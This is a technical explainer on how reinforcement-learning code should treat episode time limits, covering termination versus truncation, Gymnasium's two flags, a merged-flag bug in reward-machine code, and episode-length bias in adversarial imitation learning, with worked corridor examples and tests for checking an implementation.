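Whether the learner should bootstrap at a time limit depends on whether the limit belongs to the task. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give a separate target for each case. If the limit belongs to the task, the agent needs to know how much time it has left. With $k$ steps remaining, the target is

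$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends for any reason,}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s',k-1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the limit exists only to restart training, stopping there is a truncation, and the target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal,}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit.}\end{cases}$$

They compared these targets in a small grid with rewards of 50 and 20 at opposite corners, a penalty of 1 per move and episodes of three steps. A standard learner, which treated the limit as an ending but didn't have the time as an input, always headed for the nearer goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. A learner that had the time as an input stayed where it was in those cases. The learner that bootstrapped at the limit headed for the larger reward, which is the best policy without a limit.

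The two targets can also produce different behaviour on the same task. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. When the task itself ended after 300 steps, an agent that could observe the time learned to throw itself forward just before the end. Another agent, which trained on episodes of only 200 steps but bootstrapped at the limit, learned to hop for at least a million steps.

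Pardo and colleagues also tested a task that works like a resetting loop. The agent pushes a cube to a target for a reward of 1, and the target then moves. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, while test episodes lasted 1,000. The learner that bootstrapped at the time limit reached far more targets than the one that treated the limit as a terminal state.

Machines with rewarded sinks and resetting loops depend on this distinction, because in training often only the time limit stops them. Suppose the agent in the corridor always delivers on step 4 and then stays in the office, in a sink that gives 1 per step. If $n$ steps remain after the delivery, one sink update in every $n$ wrongly leaves out the future. With a small learning rate, the estimate settles near the solution of

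$$V = 1+\gamma\,\frac{n-1}{n}\,V.$$

| Time limit | Sink value, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Sink value, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 100 steps | 9.1 | 49.2 |
| 1,000 steps | 9.9 | 91.0 |
| Correct value | 10 | 100 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a 100-step limit cuts off half the value of the sink. The agent might then choose a different errand in training, and a programmer who later raised the limit for an unrelated reason would change that choice.

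Mistakes of this kind are common. In older versions of Gym, a widely used programming interface for environments, a single flag, `done`, marked the end of an episode, and the reason was in a separate field that many programmers didn't know about. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the successor library Gymnasium, checked the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 and found that only one handled time limits correctly. Gym 0.26 and Gymnasium therefore return two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`, and the learner should drop the next state's value only if `terminated` is true. The developers rejected designs that would have let old code keep running, because programmers would then have had no prompt to fix it.

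An episode also counts as truncated if a robot leaves its permitted area and the boundary is only a physical restriction, not part of the task. Reaching a time limit that is part of the task counts as termination.

### One flag for two kinds of ending

The code released by Toro Icarte and colleagues uses the older interface, and *rm_environment.py* combines the inner environment's `done` with the reward machine's end-of-episode signal. If a time limit inside that environment sets `done`, every counterfactual experience from that step is therefore also marked as done.

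Suppose the limit stops the agent as it moves from cell 2 to cell 3 of the corridor without coffee.

| Machine state in the experience | Correct target, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Target with the merged flag |
|---|---|---|
| No coffee (real) | 0.59 | 0 |
| Coffee in hand (counterfactual) | 0.9 | 0 |

Plain Q-learning makes only the first error, while CRM makes both, and more if it trains on several tasks at once. With a learning rate of 0.5, one timeout can cut the value of moving right with coffee in cell 2 from 0.9 to 0.45. Moving left has a value of 0.729, so the highest-valued move now leads away from the office, although the agent wasn't carrying coffee when the timeout happened. CRM also corrects such errors faster, because every later move from cell 2 to cell 3 updates the values both with and without coffee.

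A fix has to preserve the machine state as well as correct the flag. When an experience counts as finished, the code also replaces the machine state in the next observation with zeros. If a learner bootstrapped from this observation, it would be using an input that doesn't show whether the agent had coffee.

The result also depends on where the programmer applies the time limit. If the limit is outside the reward machine wrapper, the timeout never sets the inner environment's `done` flag, so the counterfactual experiences bootstrap correctly. A plain learner that relies on the outer `done` flag would still fail to bootstrap at the timeout, so comparing it with CRM would partly measure how they handle time limits.

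### Imitation learners that avoid the end or rush towards it

Mishandling the end of an episode also matters when an agent learns its reward from demonstrations. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from an expert, and the agent gets a higher reward for steps that look more like an expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that common versions give every step a reward of the same sign and implicitly give 0 after the episode ends. The agent therefore gains by prolonging the episode when the reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, and by ending it when the reward is $\log D$, which is always negative.

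In their example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and then to the goal. A perfectly trained discriminator gives the step from 1 to 2 a probability of 1/2, because that step makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the imitator's. It gives the final step 2/3, because that step makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the imitator's. The resulting rewards are about 0.3 and 0.477 (with base-10 logarithms), and the step back earns roughly 0.

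At $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the detour has 1.06, so the agent does better by taking the detour than by copying the expert. The expert's route has the higher return only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.73.

Kostrikov and colleagues showed how strong this bias can be by using an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every step. The agent received a constant reward for staying upright in Hopper and still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned anything from the expert.

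On two robot-arm tasks that the agent had to finish quickly, the always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 expert demonstrations. A third type of reward can be positive or negative, but it is mostly negative early in training because the discriminator can easily distinguish the untrained agent's behavior from the expert's. Agents then often learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

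Their remedy replaces the terminal state with a sink whose reward the discriminator learns. If experts reach the end and the agent doesn't, the discriminator can give the sink a high reward. In theory, the code could add the sink's whole discounted reward, $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$, to the last step, but they found it much more stable to store transitions in the sink and learn its value like any other state's. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks from human demonstrations.

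### Checking an implementation

The corridor is small enough to test all of this in a few minutes. A programmer can start by logging every reward after the first acceptance, with the machine's reward and the shaping reward in separate columns. For a one-off delivery, both columns should be empty or contain only zeros. In a sink that gives 1 per step, automatic shaping at $\gamma = 0.9$ adds another 1, so a log of the combined reward would show 2 per step, twice what the designer intended.

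The telescoping sum gives an exact test for each episode, because the discounted shaping rewards must add up to $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$. In the coffee task, the total is 0.9 for an episode that ends in a delivery or a breakage. For a 10-step timeout without coffee, it should be 0.9 if the code treats the time limit as an ending and 0.586 if the learner bootstraps.

Learned values should also match those calculated by hand. With shaping, the correct starting value in the corridor is 1.629, and adding the potential of −0.9 gives the original 0.729. If the learned starting value settles far from 1.629, the likely cause is an error in the rewards, potentials or flags, or too little exploration.

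Next, the programmer can train with limits of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. If the limit is only a truncation, the values should agree once the learner has explored enough. Values that rise with the limit, as in the rewarded sink above, suggest that the code is treating timeouts as endings.

A delivery on the last permitted step should have its own test, because Gymnasium can then report both `terminated` and `truncated` as true. The task has ended, so the target must be the reward alone. With CRM, the "no coffee" experience from that step should still bootstrap, because only the time limit ended it.
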